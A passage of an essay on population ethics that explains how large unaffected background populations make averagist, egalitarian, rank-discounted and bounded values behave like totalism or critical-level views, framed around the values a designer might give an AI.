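A gain to a person at welfare 5 gets three times as much weight when the bystanders are all at 10 as when they are all at 0. The ratio between any two people's weights can never exceed three, whatever the bystanders' welfare, because every weight lies between 1 − 2α and 1 + 2α. But a prioritarian who takes the square root of welfare gives gains unlimited weight as the recipient's welfare approaches zero. An AI with this egalitarian penalty would therefore act like a mild prioritarian. The designer chooses how mild by setting α, but the welfare level at which priority sets in depends on bystanders whom neither the designer nor the AI can affect and whose welfare nobody knows well.

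The background can also change the stakes. The earlier choice was between raising ten billion people from welfare 1 to 2 and creating a trillion people at 1.5. If the background is vast and everyone in it is at 0, creating the trillion is 150 times as good as helping, the same ratio as on totalism. With the half-and-half background it is 25 times as good, since each new life contributes only 0.25. If everyone in the background is at 10, each new life counts as a loss of 2.75, so creating the trillion is far worse than doing nothing. Subtracting the penalty from average welfare would raise the threshold for new lives further. With the half-and-half background, a new life would then need welfare above 5 to improve anything.

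Theorem 5 covers a view on which the background has less influence. The quasi-arithmetic average applies a concave function g to each person's welfare, averages the results and converts the result back into a welfare level. If g is the square root, a population split equally between 0 and 10 scores 2.5 instead of 5, and the 2.5 difference is in effect a penalty for inequality. This view converges with the prioritarian view f(w) = g(w) − g(m), where m is the background's own quasi-arithmetic average. The designer's choice of g determines how much priority the badly off get, and the background determines only the level, here 2.5, above which a new life is an improvement. Without bystanders, this view ranks the three outcomes A, C, B. With 20 or more bystanders split equally between 0 and 10, the order is C, B, A, as on square-root prioritarianism.

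### Rank weights that level off

Buchak assigns weights to fractions of the population, so the worst-off third keeps the same share of the total weight however many people it contains. Buchak leaves open how to extend these weights to choices that change the number of people. Tarsney and Thomas point out that the most obvious extension is equivalent to a two-factor view, so Theorem 3 applies to it. The weights in Buchak's example correspond to the average-based penalty with α = ½, under which a benefit to someone better off than everyone in the background population counts for almost nothing when that population is large.

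Other rank-discounted views attach weights to positions counted from the bottom, so the tenth-worst-off person has the same weight in a village as in a galaxy. On bounded versions, the weights fall towards some positive limit L without reaching it. By Theorem 6, these views converge with totalism if nobody in the foreground is worse off than the worst-off member of the background. If the background is large enough, every foreground life has a vast number of people at or below its level, so its weight is practically L. Adding a foreground life also moves better-off members of the background up one position, which lowers their weights, but the resulting loss tends to zero if the weights flatten out smoothly.

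Weights of 1 + 1/k for the k-th worst-off person show how quickly this can happen. With nobody else in existence, they give the ranking A, C, B. Adding one bystander at welfare 0 reverses it to B, C, A, which is the totalist ranking. The theorem has to exclude lives below the whole background because enlarging the background would not change their rank from the bottom. With these weights, a unit of welfare for a single person worse off than everyone else would keep its weight of 2, while the weight for better-off people would fall towards 1 as the background grew.

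### Geometric weights

Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, proposed ordering people from worst-off to best-off and giving them weights that shrink by a constant factor β, between 0 and 1, from each person to the next. In the simplified form that Tarsney and Thomas use, V(X) = βX₁ + β²X₂ + β³X₃ + …, where X₁ is the welfare of the worst-off person. Because the weights have a finite sum, this view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. With β = 0.99, they add up to 99, so no population at welfare 1, however large, is worth more than two people at 100. The view also avoids what Asheim and Zuber call the Very Sadistic Conclusion, that for any population with terrible lives there is some worse population with lives worth living. Critical-level views with a positive critical level lead to that conclusion.

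Asheim and Zuber derive these weights from seven axioms. The most relevant one here requires that whenever one population is better than another, there is a welfare level at which arbitrarily large, perfectly equal populations rank between the two. Spears and Stefánsson (2021) argue in *Additively-separable and rank-discounted variable-population social welfare functions* that this axiom, together with some uncontroversial criteria, excludes the Repugnant Conclusion without the other new axioms.

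The finite sum causes trouble when the background is large. Tarsney and Thomas give an example in which N bystanders are all at welfare 100. One option adds two people at 99, and the other adds one person at 98 and one at 1,000. The first option is better by

β − β² − 900β^(N+2).

The first term is the extra unit that the worst-off person gets. The second is the loss from having someone at 99, instead of a bystander at 100, in second place. The last is the 900 units by which the person at 1,000 exceeds a bystander, multiplied by the weight of last place. With β = 0.99, the expression is positive from N = 1,135 onward, which means that two people at 99 are then better than one at 98 and one at 1,000. Replacing 1,000 with a billion raises the threshold only to about 2,520. Moving β closer to 1 raises the threshold but does not remove it. Even if β is one part in a billion below 1, the threshold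 in the original case is about 28 billion bystanders, fewer than the number of humans who have ever lived.

Under geometric weights, the better-off person's weight relative to the worse-off person's shrinks toward zero as more bystanders come between them in the line. No standard additive view behaves like this, because an additive view that counts every gain in welfare as an improvement fixes how much a given gain to one person is worth relative to a given gain to another, however many bystanders there are. Slower discounting need not have this effect either. If the k-th person's weight were 1/k, someone halfway along the line would always have twice the weight of someone at the end, however long the line grew.

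Theorem 7 identifies the limit as critical-level leximin, which gives absolute priority to the worse off. Of two populations of the same size, the better one is the one whose worst-off person has the higher welfare level. If those levels are equal, leximin compares the next-worst-off pair, and so on. If the populations differ in size, it first adds people to the smaller one until the sizes match, all at a critical level c, which is the highest welfare level in the background. The theorem requires the background to include lives between any two welfare levels that occur in the foreground, as well as below and above all of them. The bystanders at 100 do not meet that requirement, but their effect is the same.

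Leximin is separable, so an AI with geometric weights could also ignore everything about a large enough background of this type except the welfare of its best-off member.

### The Snobbish Conclusion

The critical level rises towards the highest welfare in the background population because adding a life changes everyone else's rank. Suppose N bystanders are at 100 and an AI adds someone at a lower welfare w. The newcomer ranks first and moves everyone else back one place. This subtracts 100 − w at the rank with the most weight and adds 100 at the rank with the least, so adding the person is an improvement only if w exceeds 100 × (1 − βᴺ). With β = 0.99, that level is about 10 for ten bystanders, 63 for a hundred and 99.996 for a thousand. Asheim and Zuber had already noted that the critical level depends on who else exists and can lie anywhere up to the welfare of the best-off person.

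Tarsney and Thomas call one consequence the Snobbish Conclusion. In some circumstances, adding one life slightly worse than the best in the background makes things so much worse that no number of even better lives could make up for it. In the present example, 985 bystanders are enough for this to happen. No number of additional people at 200 can then outweigh the loss from adding one person at 99, because together they share only the small weight that remains beyond the bystanders' places.

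"This seems crazy to us", they write. They could just about understand the conclusion if the view held that creating anyone is bad, but the geometric view counts the same life at 99 as an improvement if everyone in the background is below 99. They could also understand an objection that the new life lowers the average or increases inequality. But the geometric view's objection depends only on how many slightly better lives already exist, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like.

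Asheim and Zuber wrote their defences before the Snobbish Conclusion appeared, but they had already seen much of what leads to it. In their 2014 paper, they prove that if we copy two populations enough times, geometric weights rank the copies as a form of leximin does. They also reject that form of leximin because it ranks any population below a single person who is slightly better off than the population's worst-off member.

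Asheim and Zuber (2018), in *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*, give the fullest argument for dropping the requirement that copying every person the same number of times never changes a ranking. They start from two "tyrannies" described by the economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden. In one, tiny gains to enough well-off people justify a large sacrifice by the worst off. In the other, a small gain to the worst off justifies sacrifices by a great many others. Asheim and Zuber prove that a broad class of rank-based views must fall into one or the other if they meet the copying requirement. They then show that views without it can avoid both if their weights fall fast enough.

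However, their test for avoiding the second tyranny considers only cases in which everyone except one person gains. An AI whose choices leave a background population untouched never faces such a case. For other cases, Asheim and Zuber concede that a slight gain to one badly off person can outweigh large losses to many better-off people if enough others occupy the ranks in between. A background population may fill those ranks. They also mention weights that fall to zero after some rank R. With such weights, if R bystanders are worse off than everyone in the foreground, the AI has no reason to prefer one option over another.

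Asheim and Zuber accept that giving up the copying requirement makes it "essential to take into account" people whom a policy does not affect. Counting fewer of these people could soften the consequences, and they favour an interpretation on which the population consists of people who are alive now or will live later, which would remove the dead from the background. But they also acknowledge that the dead must count for the ranking to be consistent over time. Otherwise, the passing of a generation could by itself change which plan is best.

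## Values limited to a region, a generation or one's own effect

The convergence results apply only if an AI's values take the background population into account. Asheim and Zuber were inclined to leave out the dead. A designer who wanted an AI to keep its averagist or egalitarian character could go further by limiting its values to the region it can affect, averaging welfare within each generation instead of over everyone, or capping the value of the AI's own effect.

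### Counting only the AI's causal future

Under a causal domain restriction, an agent applies its axiology only to beings in its causal future, the part of space and time that its actions could influence. Since no influence travels faster than light, this is presumably the agent's future light cone, which is every event that a light signal sent now could reach. Nick Bostrom discussed such restrictions for infinite universes in 2011. Tarsney and Thomas consider whether averagists and egalitarians could use one to avoid convergence.

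Many people feel that the welfare of ancient humans cannot matter to a decision today. Restricting an AI's values to its future light cone would exclude that welfare on the fairly principled ground that nobody can now change it. An averagist AI would also not need to estimate the welfare of prehistoric fish, or of aliens in galaxies it can never reach. If the light cone contained no bystanders, meaning individuals the choice doesn't affect, the AI would again prefer raising ten billion people from welfare 1 to 2 over creating any number of new people at 1.5.

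However, an act can improve the agent's light cone while making the world worse, or the reverse. Suppose that 80 people have lived and died at welfare 0, ten people are alive at welfare 10, and an averagist AI could add ten more at welfare 5. Adding them would raise the average over everyone who ever lives from about 1.1 to 1.5, but would lower the average in the light cone from 10 to 7.5. An AI restricted to its light cone would therefore refuse to make a change that improves the world by averagist standards. Tarsney and Thomas object that this restriction gives up the most appealing idea in consequentialism, that we have reason to make the world better from an impartial point of view. The objection is strong against someone who believes averagism is the correct account of which worlds are better, but it matters less to a designer who only wants an AI with manageable goals.

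Such a designer would still have to worry about conflicts between agents with the same values. In an example from Tarsney and Thomas, agents A and B are averagists with perfect information, and each counts only its own light cone. A acts first and can create either one person at welfare 0 who will die before B acts (X) or one person at welfare −1 who will live after B acts (Y). B can then create either three people at welfare 5 (Z) or one person at welfare 6 (W).

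| Choices | Average in A's light cone | Average in B's light cone |
|---|---|---|
| X, then Z | 15/4 = 3.75 | 15/3 = 5 |
| X, then W | 6/2 = 3 | 6 |
| Y, then Z | 14/4 = 3.5 | 14/4 = 3.5 |
| Y, then W | 5/2 = 2.5 | 5/2 = 2.5 |

If A chooses X, B no longer counts the person whom A created, and prefers W to Z. If A chooses Y, the person at −1 is in B's light cone, and B prefers Z because three good lives dilute the bad one more than one would. A can foresee this, so A is choosing between averages of 3 and 3.5, and picks Y, creating a life worse than nothing in order to change B's choice. The result is Y and Z, although both agents consider X and Z better.

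The conflict requires both averagism and the restriction. If the two agents averaged over everyone, B would choose Z after X, since 3.75 is more than 3. If they were totalists, B would choose Z whatever A did, because Z adds 15 units of welfare and W adds only 6. Tarsney and Thomas say the argument essentially comes from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, and they leave readers to decide how damaging it is. They add that one agent can have the same conflict with its own later self, but might avoid it by resolute choice, which means sticking to an earlier plan even when another option looks better. A single AI that could bind itself this way would get X and Z. Two AIs would need an agreement that B could not break, since once A has chosen X, B gains by switching to W.

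The restriction may not prevent convergence, because a light cone can contain a large background population. Most choices hardly change how many wild animals will live at each welfare level over the next century, even if they change which animals those are. Tarsney and Thomas conservatively estimate this group at 10¹² mammals, or 10¹⁴ vertebrates. They argue that, in most choices, most people alive now or in the near future also belong to the background population. For example, spending a million dollars on malaria bed nets or on reducing the risk of human extinction makes only a tiny difference to the number of these people at each welfare level.

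How much this matters depends on whether one looks at how the AI ranks outcomes or at how much better it considers one than another. If those 10¹² mammals have an average welfare of about zero, they far exceed the 3.4 billion bystanders needed to make an averagist AI prefer creating a trillion people with welfare 1.5 to helping the existing ten billion. They would also be enough if the AI could create 10³² people. But the AI would then consider creating them only about 150 times as good as helping, whereas a totalist AI would consider it about 10²² times as good. An AI with restricted averagist values might therefore often choose as a totalist would between guaranteed outcomes, but take far smaller risks for the sake of a very large future.

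### Averaging within each generation

Averaging over each generation separately also excludes the distant past. *The Sum of Averages* (Grill 2023) proposes dividing time into periods, such as years, and averaging the lifetime welfare of the people born in each one. A population's value is the sum of these averages, V = a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …, where a₁ is the average for people born in the first period. Past generations add the same amount to every option, so they cancel out. This avoids the objection that an averagist would need to study ancient Egypt before deciding whether to have a child.

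Grill defends the sum of averages by appealing to what people hope for. We hope that the people born in 2100 will have good lives and that humanity will last a long time, but few of us hope that a great many people will be born in 2100. Averagism reflects the first hope but places no value on survival as such, while totalism makes numbers matter as much as quality. On the sum of averages, an outcome is better if each generation has good lives and if there are more generations, but not if the generations are larger.

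Assigning people to their year of birth prevents the view from favouring early deaths. Suppose instead that each life counted in every year it lasted. One person lives to 80 with a lifetime welfare of 90. Another either lives to 80 with a welfare of 50 or dies at 70 with 48. The yearly averages add up to 5,600 if the second person lives to 80 and 5,730 if they die at 70, because the low average then lasts for fewer years. Under Grill's rule, dying earlier affects the total only through the person's own welfare, because it cannot change anybody's year of birth.

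Under the formula, the choice between helping ten billion existing people and creating a trillion new ones depends on when people are born. If the existing people were born over the last hundred years, raising each person's welfare from 1 to 2 adds 1 to each of a hundred yearly averages, or 100 in total. Creating people at 1.5 adds 1.5 for each year in which some of them are born, if nobody else would have been born then. Creating them is therefore better if their births are spread over at least 67 years, whether there are a trillion of them or a thousand. However, Grill would not apply the formula to the existing people, because Grill holds that averaging suits only future lives with positive welfare and that a wider theory must value other lives in another way.

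*Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) replies that the view can favour a change that makes everyone worse off. In the paper's example, the same three people exist with or without the change, which delays one person's birth to the next period and lowers each person's welfare by one unit.

| | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare of people born in period 1 | 21 and 31, average 26 | 30 |
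| Welfare of people born in period 2 | 11, average 11 | 10 and 20, average 15 |
| Sum of averages | 37 | 45 |
| Total welfare | 63 | 60 |
| Average of all three | 21 | 20 |

The person who moves was below average in the first period but is above average in the second, so moving raises both averages. Totalism and averagism both count the change as a loss. Tarsney and colleagues consider the problem decisive against the view, because it treats generations as if they had interests that could outweigh those of every person in them. They extend the problem to other theories that divide people into groups and sum the groups' averages. If people can move between groups, any such theory between averagism and totalism can favour making everyone worse off.

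In the original paper, Grill defends part of what produces this result. In one example, moving a person at welfare 90 from a year in which everyone is at 90 to a year whose only other member is at 10 raises the sum from 100 to 140, although nobody's welfare changes. Grill accepts this, arguing that it is better for all generations to do well than for some to do well and others badly. That is reasonable to value, but it does not explain why a better pattern across generations should outweigh a loss to every person, and the paper does not discuss such a case. Limiting the view to future people with positive welfare does not help, since everyone in the example could be such a person.

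The sum of averages also lets people who are unaffected by a choice influence it. An ancient Mesoamerican's decision to have a child would depend on the welfare of Egyptians born in the same year, even though neither people could cross the ocean between them. If animals count, it would be better to avoid having a happy child in a year when periodical cicadas hatch, because the child would raise that year's average by less. For people in distant galaxies, relativity implies that observers moving at different speeds can disagree about who was born first, so the ranking of populations could depend on which observer's measure of time the AI uses.

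If an AI counts all these contemporaries, something like convergence returns within each year. With a large background population in every year, the AI would act almost as if it held a critical-level view, with each year's average as that year's critical level. It would also give more weight to lives that began in years with fewer other births. Grill would have to exclude animals and aliens as well as the dead to keep the view's distinctive verdicts.

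### A ceiling on the value of the universe

A bounded value function sets a limit that the value of an outcome can approach but never exceed. One reason to want a limit is that additive values can favour extreme gambles. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill (Forethought, August 2025), describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and very happy lives in our solar system. If value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses well, a guarantee of this future is worth much less than a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future spread over billions of galaxies, with extinction otherwise. If value instead had a ceiling that the common-sense utopia came close to, the guarantee would be worth more than the gamble.

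Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a ceiling on the value of the whole universe would rarely have this effect. The universe probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, so humanity can change its total value only slightly. A smooth value function is nearly a straight line over such a small range, so an AI with this kind of ceiling would act much as if its values had no bound.

Suppose the choice is between helping ten billion existing people and creating a trillion new ones. Let T be the total welfare in the universe, in units of ten billion, and let the universe's value be T / (T + 1), which rises with T but never reaches 1. The existing people contribute 1 to T. Helping them adds another 1, and creating the trillion adds 150. If no one else exists, helping raises the value from 1/2 to 2/3, and creating raises it from 1/2 to 151/152, a gain only about three times as large. This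 ratio changes if there is welfare elsewhere in the universe.

| Welfare elsewhere, in units of ten billion | Gain from creating ÷ gain from helping |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 100 | 61 |
| 10,000 | 148 |
| 1,000,000 | 150 |

The ratio approaches the totalist figure of 150, as it did for averagism. Unlike averagism, this view ranks options exactly as totalism does whenever their results are certain, because T / (T + 1) always rises with T. It differs from totalism only in how it treats risk, and enough welfare elsewhere removes most of that difference.

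The argument depends on two assumptions. One is that the rest of the universe contains a large amount of net welfare, not just many beings. In the example above, adding a trillion bystanders at welfare 0 would leave T unchanged and the curve just as bent. So would adding any number of good and bad lives whose welfare cancelled out.

The other assumption is that the curve straightens as T grows. T / (T + 1) does, but some bounded curves do not. If the universe's value is 1 − e^(−T), each additional unit of welfare is worth about 63 per cent less than the one before it, however many units there already are. Creating the trillion people is then about 1.6 times as good as helping, whatever exists elsewhere. This curve would be nearly straight over the range of our choices only if its designer stretched it so that all the welfare we could create would barely bring the value closer to the ceiling.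 An AI with the unstretched curve would stay cautious in a huge universe. The drawback is that if it were unsure how much welfare existed elsewhere, its choices would depend almost entirely on the possibilities with the least welfare, because its actions would matter so much more in those.

### A ceiling on one's own difference

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that someone who wants a ceiling with practical effect should apply it to the difference humanity makes, ignoring how much value exists elsewhere. If the value of improving the world by d units is d / (d + 1), helping the ten billion is worth 1/2 and creating the trillion is worth 150/151, or about twice as much, whatever the size of the universe. The ceiling must be low enough for humanity to get fairly close to it with the resources it can reach. Otherwise, the curve is again nearly straight over the range of differences humanity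 can make.

This proposal can lead an AI to choose an option that gives the universe worse prospects. Suppose life is equally likely to be common or rare, and the rest of the universe is worth 10 if life is common and 0 if it is rare. A safe project adds 10 either way. A settlement project adds 21 if life is rare, but only 1 if it is common, because others have taken most of the good planets.

| | Life is rare | Life is common |
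|---|---|---|
| Universe after the safe project | 10 | 20 |
| Universe after the settlement project | 21 | 11 |

The safe project gives equal chances of a universe worth 10 or 20, and the settlement project gives equal chances of 11 or 21. Settlement stochastically dominates the safe project, because it is at least as likely to produce a universe that reaches any given level of value, and more likely for some levels. But if the AI values its own difference d at d / (d + 10), the safe project scores 0.5 and settlement about 0.38. A ceiling on the value of the universe could not produce this preference for the safe project, since any function that always rises with the universe's total value favours settlement.

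Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, distinguish a desire that the world be better from a desire to make a difference to how good it is. They show that the second desire, combined with risk aversion, can violate stochastic dominance and can also defeat a group's shared purpose. For example, a thousand AIs might each choose between adding 1 unit of value for certain and taking an independent gamble with an even chance of adding 3 units or nothing. If each values adding d units at d / (d + 1), each prefers the certain unit, which scores 0.5, to the gamble, which has an expected score of 0.375. Each AI avoids a risk of failure that would hardly affect the group's total, and together they add 1,000 units when they would almost certainly have added about 1,500 by gambling.

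A designer who accepted these consequences would also have to decide how to combine good and bad things. Forethought distinguishes applying the bounded function to goods and bads separately from applying it to goods minus bads. Suppose the function is x / (x + 2) for x units of good, with a mirror image for bads. One future has 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and another has 5 of good and none of bad. If goods and bads are counted separately, the first future scores 0.83 − 0.33 = 0.5 and the second 0.71, so the second ranks higher. If they are counted jointly, the first scores 9/11, or 0.82, and the second still scores 0.71, so the first ranks higher.

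Moorhouse and MacAskill consider separate counting the more natural method, but it makes tiny quantities of bad things enormously important. Suppose that the common-sense utopia, which occupies one star system, is halfway to the ceiling for goods, and that the curve for bads is the mirror image. A civilisation fills all 10²² star systems within reach and devotes one part in 10²² of its resources to bad things. Its goods have a value of almost 1, but one star system's worth of bads subtracts 0.5, so the civilisation falls just short of half the value it could have achieved. The same fraction of today's global wealth of about $400 trillion would be four millionths of a cent. If bads have no ceiling, or a higher one than goods, an even smaller quantity would cause the same loss.

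Joint counting tolerates a few flaws, but it can make a future's value jump suddenly. Suppose that N galaxies of good things exactly offset one galaxy of bad things. A future with a million galaxies of bads and N million galaxies of goods then has no more value than extinction, but adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would raise its value halfway to the maximum. If there is no limit on how bad a future can be, joint counting may also favour extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of an excellent one. If there is a limit and the world is already near it, an AI could accept an even chance of vastly more suffering in return for an even chance of enough good to offset the existing suffering.

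### A separate ceiling for each kind of experience

MacAskill has since proposed a view that applies ceilings on value across the whole universe but does not treat all welfare as interchangeable. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft based on work with Tarsney, measures value by how fully the universe realises the range of possible good experiences. Each region of that range contains similar experiences, and its value is a bounded function of the total welfare in and near it. Adding near-copies brings diminishing returns, so a varied world is better than an equally happy one that repeats a single experience. Unlike averagism and totalism, the view ranks populations partly by the kinds of experience they contain, not by welfare levels alone.

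On this view, distant beings matter only if their experiences resemble those that the AI could create. Suppose that the value of each region of possible experience is x / (x + 1), where x is the welfare it contains. If nobody in the universe has experiences in a region, one unit of welfare there adds 0.5. If beings elsewhere have already supplied 99 units, another unit adds about 0.0001, so a unit in the empty region is worth roughly 5,000 times as much. An AI with these values would respond to a large background population by looking for experiences that nobody else had. In the empty region, ten units would still be worth only 1.8 times as much as one, however much welfare the other regions contained.

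The draft suggests that returns stay almost constant until a region contains an enormous number of similar experiences, which would soften this effect and make the view behave much like totalism in ordinary cases. But if the same structure applies to suffering, then in a universe that already contains enough suffering of some kind, adding any further amount of it could do less harm than one barely good life does good. MacAskill regards the treatment of very bad worlds as the strongest argument against the view. Letting suffering add up without limit would avoid this result, but an AI could then prefer guaranteed enormous suffering to a nearly certain utopia that carried a tiny risk of even more suffering.

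## The case for rejecting values that depend on distant strangers

Limiting an AI's values to a region or a generation keeps averagism or egalitarianism but leaves out some of the bystanders. Many philosophers instead think the influence of bystanders is a reason to reject these theories. Their oldest argument concerns the decision whether to have a child.

### Stone Age people and ancient Egyptians

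Under averagism, whether having a child makes the world better depends on the average welfare of everyone else who ever lives, including people who died thousands of years ago. McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, objected that it is hard to see why the number and welfare of Stone Age people should bear on whether someone has a child now. Parfit (1984) used ancient Egypt as the example in *Reasons and Persons*, writing that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children". Philosophers now call this the Egyptology objection.

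McMahan also showed how historical evidence could reverse an averagist's choice. Suppose that 10,000 people are alive at welfare 1, and we can add either 100,000 people at 5 or 1,000 people at 50. The average would be 4.64 with the larger group and 5.45 with the smaller, so averagism favours the smaller. Now suppose we find out about a million people who lived in the recent past, also at welfare 1. Including them changes the averages to 1.36 and 1.05, so averagism favours the larger group. By the threshold formula for averagism, records of 2,821 such people would have been enough to reverse the choice.

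Part of the problem is practical, because nobody can find out how well everyone in history lived. McMahan accepted that an averagist could reply that we lack some of the information any theory about consequences requires, and based the objection on relevance instead. A large background population reduces the practical problem. If a hundred billion people have lived, and a hundred million of them were ancient Egyptians, then raising our estimate of the Egyptians' average welfare by 10 units raises the overall average by only 0.01. Few decisions are close enough for that to matter. But an averagist AI would still need to estimate its critical level, which is the average welfare of the whole background population.

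Parfit objected to some of averagism's implications as well as to its reasons. If Adam and Eve have wonderful lives, averagism implies that it would be worse if a billion billion people with lives almost as good lived after them. With Adam and Eve at welfare 100 and the others at 99, the average falls from 100 to about 99. But if a single earlier person had welfare 0, the later people would raise the average from 66.7 to about 99, and averagism would imply that their existence is better. Bystanders can therefore help averagism avoid one of Parfit's objections, but only by strengthening the Egyptology objection, because whether a billion billion good lives improve the world then depends on one stranger's life.

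Separability is the requirement that bystanders never affect a ranking. Tarsney and colleagues note that only additive views satisfy full separability, given some standard assumptions, such as that the ranking is complete and that raising anyone's welfare is an improvement. But they think the Egyptology objection need not require full separability. An egalitarian might object only to inequality between people who trade with each other or belong to the same political community. The welfare of a child's neighbours could then affect whether it is good to have the child, which is much easier to believe than that the welfare of ancient Egyptians could.

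Tarsney and Thomas's theorems do not cover egalitarianism about people who share a society, because the theorems assume that inequality depends only on the proportion of people at each welfare level. If a designer made an AI value total welfare minus a penalty for inequality within each community, people in unreachable galaxies would not affect its choices, however many there were. The Egyptology objection is therefore strong against averagism and against egalitarianism about the whole universe, but weak against this kind of egalitarianism.

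### Repugnant Addition and Strong Sadistic Addition

Averagism appeals to many people because it seems to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and the Strong Sadistic Conclusion, which both trouble additive views. The Strong Sadistic Conclusion, essentially Asheim and Zuber's Very Sadistic Conclusion, is that enough lives worth living can be worse than any given number of terrible ones.

An additive view with value Σ f(w), where f is continuous and always rises with welfare w, implies exactly one of these conclusions. If f(0) is zero or more, every life worth living has positive value, and enough lives barely worth living are better than any number of excellent ones. If f(0) is negative, lives just above zero also have negative value, and enough of them are worse than any number of terrible lives. Averagism implies neither conclusion, since a population at welfare 1, whatever its size, has a lower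 average than one at 100 and a higher average than one at −100.

Tarsney and Thomas show that averagism nevertheless implies a close relative of each conclusion once there are bystanders:

- Repugnant Addition: for any positive welfare levels w₁ < w₂ and any population X with everyone at w₂, there are a population Y with everyone at w₁ and a background Z such that Y + Z is better than X + Z.
- Strong Sadistic Addition: for any population X with everyone at the same negative welfare level, there are a population Y with everyone at positive welfare and a background Z such that X + Z is better than Y + Z.

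A thousand bystanders are enough to illustrate both.

| Bystanders | People added | Average of everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at 0 | 1 at 100 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 at 0 | 200 at 1 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 at 10 | 1 at −100 | 9.89 |
| 1,000 at 10 | 100 at 1 | 9.18 |

With bystanders at 0, averagism, like totalism, prefers 200 barely good lives to one excellent life. With bystanders at 10, it acts like a critical-level view with a critical level of 10. Each life at 1 then counts as a loss of 9, so a hundred of them count as a loss of 900, which is worse than the loss of 110 from one life at −100. The first preference holds with at least 199 bystanders, and the second with at least 13.

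Variable value views also imply both Repugnant Addition and Strong Sadistic Addition, as do all natural versions of egalitarianism with a penalty for inequality. The implications of rank-discounted views depend on their weights. If the weights level off above zero, the view implies Repugnant Addition, and it also implies Strong Sadistic Addition if there is no limit to how good a life can be. If the weights are geometric, the view avoids Repugnant Addition and implies Strong Sadistic Addition only if there is no such limit, but it leads to the Snobbish Conclusion.

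The background's average can also be negative. In Parfit's Hell Three, tyrants make almost everyone's life much worse than nothing, and truthfully promise that any new children will suffer slightly less. Averagism implies that people ought to have the children. It also implies that adding a thousand miserable children is better than adding one very happy child. If a thousand people are at −100, adding a thousand children at −90 raises the average to −95, while adding one child at 100 raises it only to −99.8.

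Tarsney and Thomas find the two additions nearly as hard to accept as the original conclusions. They add that a view implying both is in one respect worse than any additive view, which implies only one of the originals. This comparison has less force for a designer than for a philosopher, because a philosopher tests a theory against every possible background, while an AI acts in one universe, where the background has one average. If that background is large, an averagist AI acts as if it held a single critical-level view, and so faces roughly that view's problem. However, the designer doesn't know which problem that will be, as they would if they chose an additive view.

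### How many theories have the same problem

Averagism is far from the only view with this implication. Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant conclusions*, argue that economists had defined the Repugnant Conclusion too narrowly by comparing whole populations without bystanders, since every real choice leaves at least the dead unaffected. They propose a definition that allows bystanders, which amounts to Repugnant Addition. They also extend Arrhenius's harsher "very repugnant" conclusion in the same way, so that it says creating many barely good lives along with any number of terrible ones can be better than creating excellent lives.

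Their main theorem is that a ranking implies the very repugnant version, with bystanders allowed, if it is complete and consistent, ignores who lives each life, and meets two further conditions. The first, Aggregation, requires that any fixed group of people matter less and less to the overall level of welfare as the number of other people grows. That is, if enough other people are at some level, the whole population, including the group, is worse than one with everyone slightly above that level and better than one with everyone slightly below it. The second is a modest judgement about perfectly equal populations. For example, it is enough that such a population with positive welfare is always better than one with negative welfare. Totalism, prioritarianism, averagism, variable value views and many egalitarian views meet these conditions.

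The proof uses dilution twice, as averagism illustrates when there are 10,000 bystanders at welfare 0. Adding ten people at 100 raises the average only to about 0.10, because the bystanders dilute the excellent lives. Adding ten people at −100 and 3,000 people at 1 instead raises it to about 0.15, because the barely good lives dilute the terrible ones.

Averagism can even favour a repugnant choice where totalism does not. In a case from Spears and Budolfson, ten bystanders each have a welfare of −10, and we can add either ten people at 9 or 10,000 people at a millionth of a unit. Totalism favours the ten good lives, because they add 90 units of welfare and the 10,000 nearly empty lives add only a hundredth of a unit. Averagism favours the 10,000 lives, because they raise the average to about −0.01, while the ten good lives raise it only to −0.5.

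The theorem does not cover critical-level views with a positive c, geometric rank weights, or maximin, which ranks outcomes by their worst-off member. To include them, Spears and Budolfson widen the definition again, so that the many tiny benefits may go to people who would exist anyway. They then prove that every ranking they know of in population economics has some repugnant implication.

This wider result is less troubling than it sounds. Suppose a million people each have a welfare level of −101. We can either create ten people at 100 and leave the million as they are, or create ten people at −100 and raise each of the million by one unit. All the main theories favour the second option, and that choice fits the wider definition. But many people would think it right to relieve a million people in misery, even slightly, so the case hardly shows that every theory shares the fault Parfit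 found in totalism.

Spears and Budolfson conclude that the Repugnant Conclusion cannot help us choose between theories, since none avoids it. Their theorem thus removes a reason to prefer averagism to totalism, but gives no reason to reject averagism. The step from the theorem to their conclusion assumes that a choice which is repugnant without bystanders is just as repugnant with them. An averagist could deny this, but would then have to explain why the bystanders matter, and according to the Egyptology objection they do not.

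The theorem also requires only that some background lead to a repugnant choice, which leaves open whether the real background does. Spears and Stefánsson (2024) tested two leading variable value views against plausible assumptions about the size and welfare of the world's population over time. They found that both views become nearly totalist and imply conclusions that should seem repugnant, given one weak added requirement about when extra good lives do no harm.

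Franz and Spears (2020), in *Mere Addition is equivalent to avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion*, prove a related result about adding suffering. Mere Addition is the principle that adding people with lives worth living never makes a population worse. Averagism violates it whenever the new lives are below average. The ordinary Sadistic Conclusion is that adding people with negative welfare is sometimes better than adding people with positive welfare. For example, if ten people are at 10, adding one person at −1 is better under averagism than adding five people at 1, because the average is 9 rather than 7.

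Franz and Spears show that, under modest assumptions, any ranking that violates Mere Addition implies the Sadistic Conclusion. If adding one person at some positive welfare level makes a population worse, adding one person at 0 must make it worse still. They assume that if adding people at some level is bad, adding some larger number at that level is even worse, so adding several people at 0 is worse than adding one. If tiny changes in welfare never cause jumps in the ranking, it is also worse to add several people slightly above 0, whose lives are worth living, than one person slightly below 0, whose life is not.

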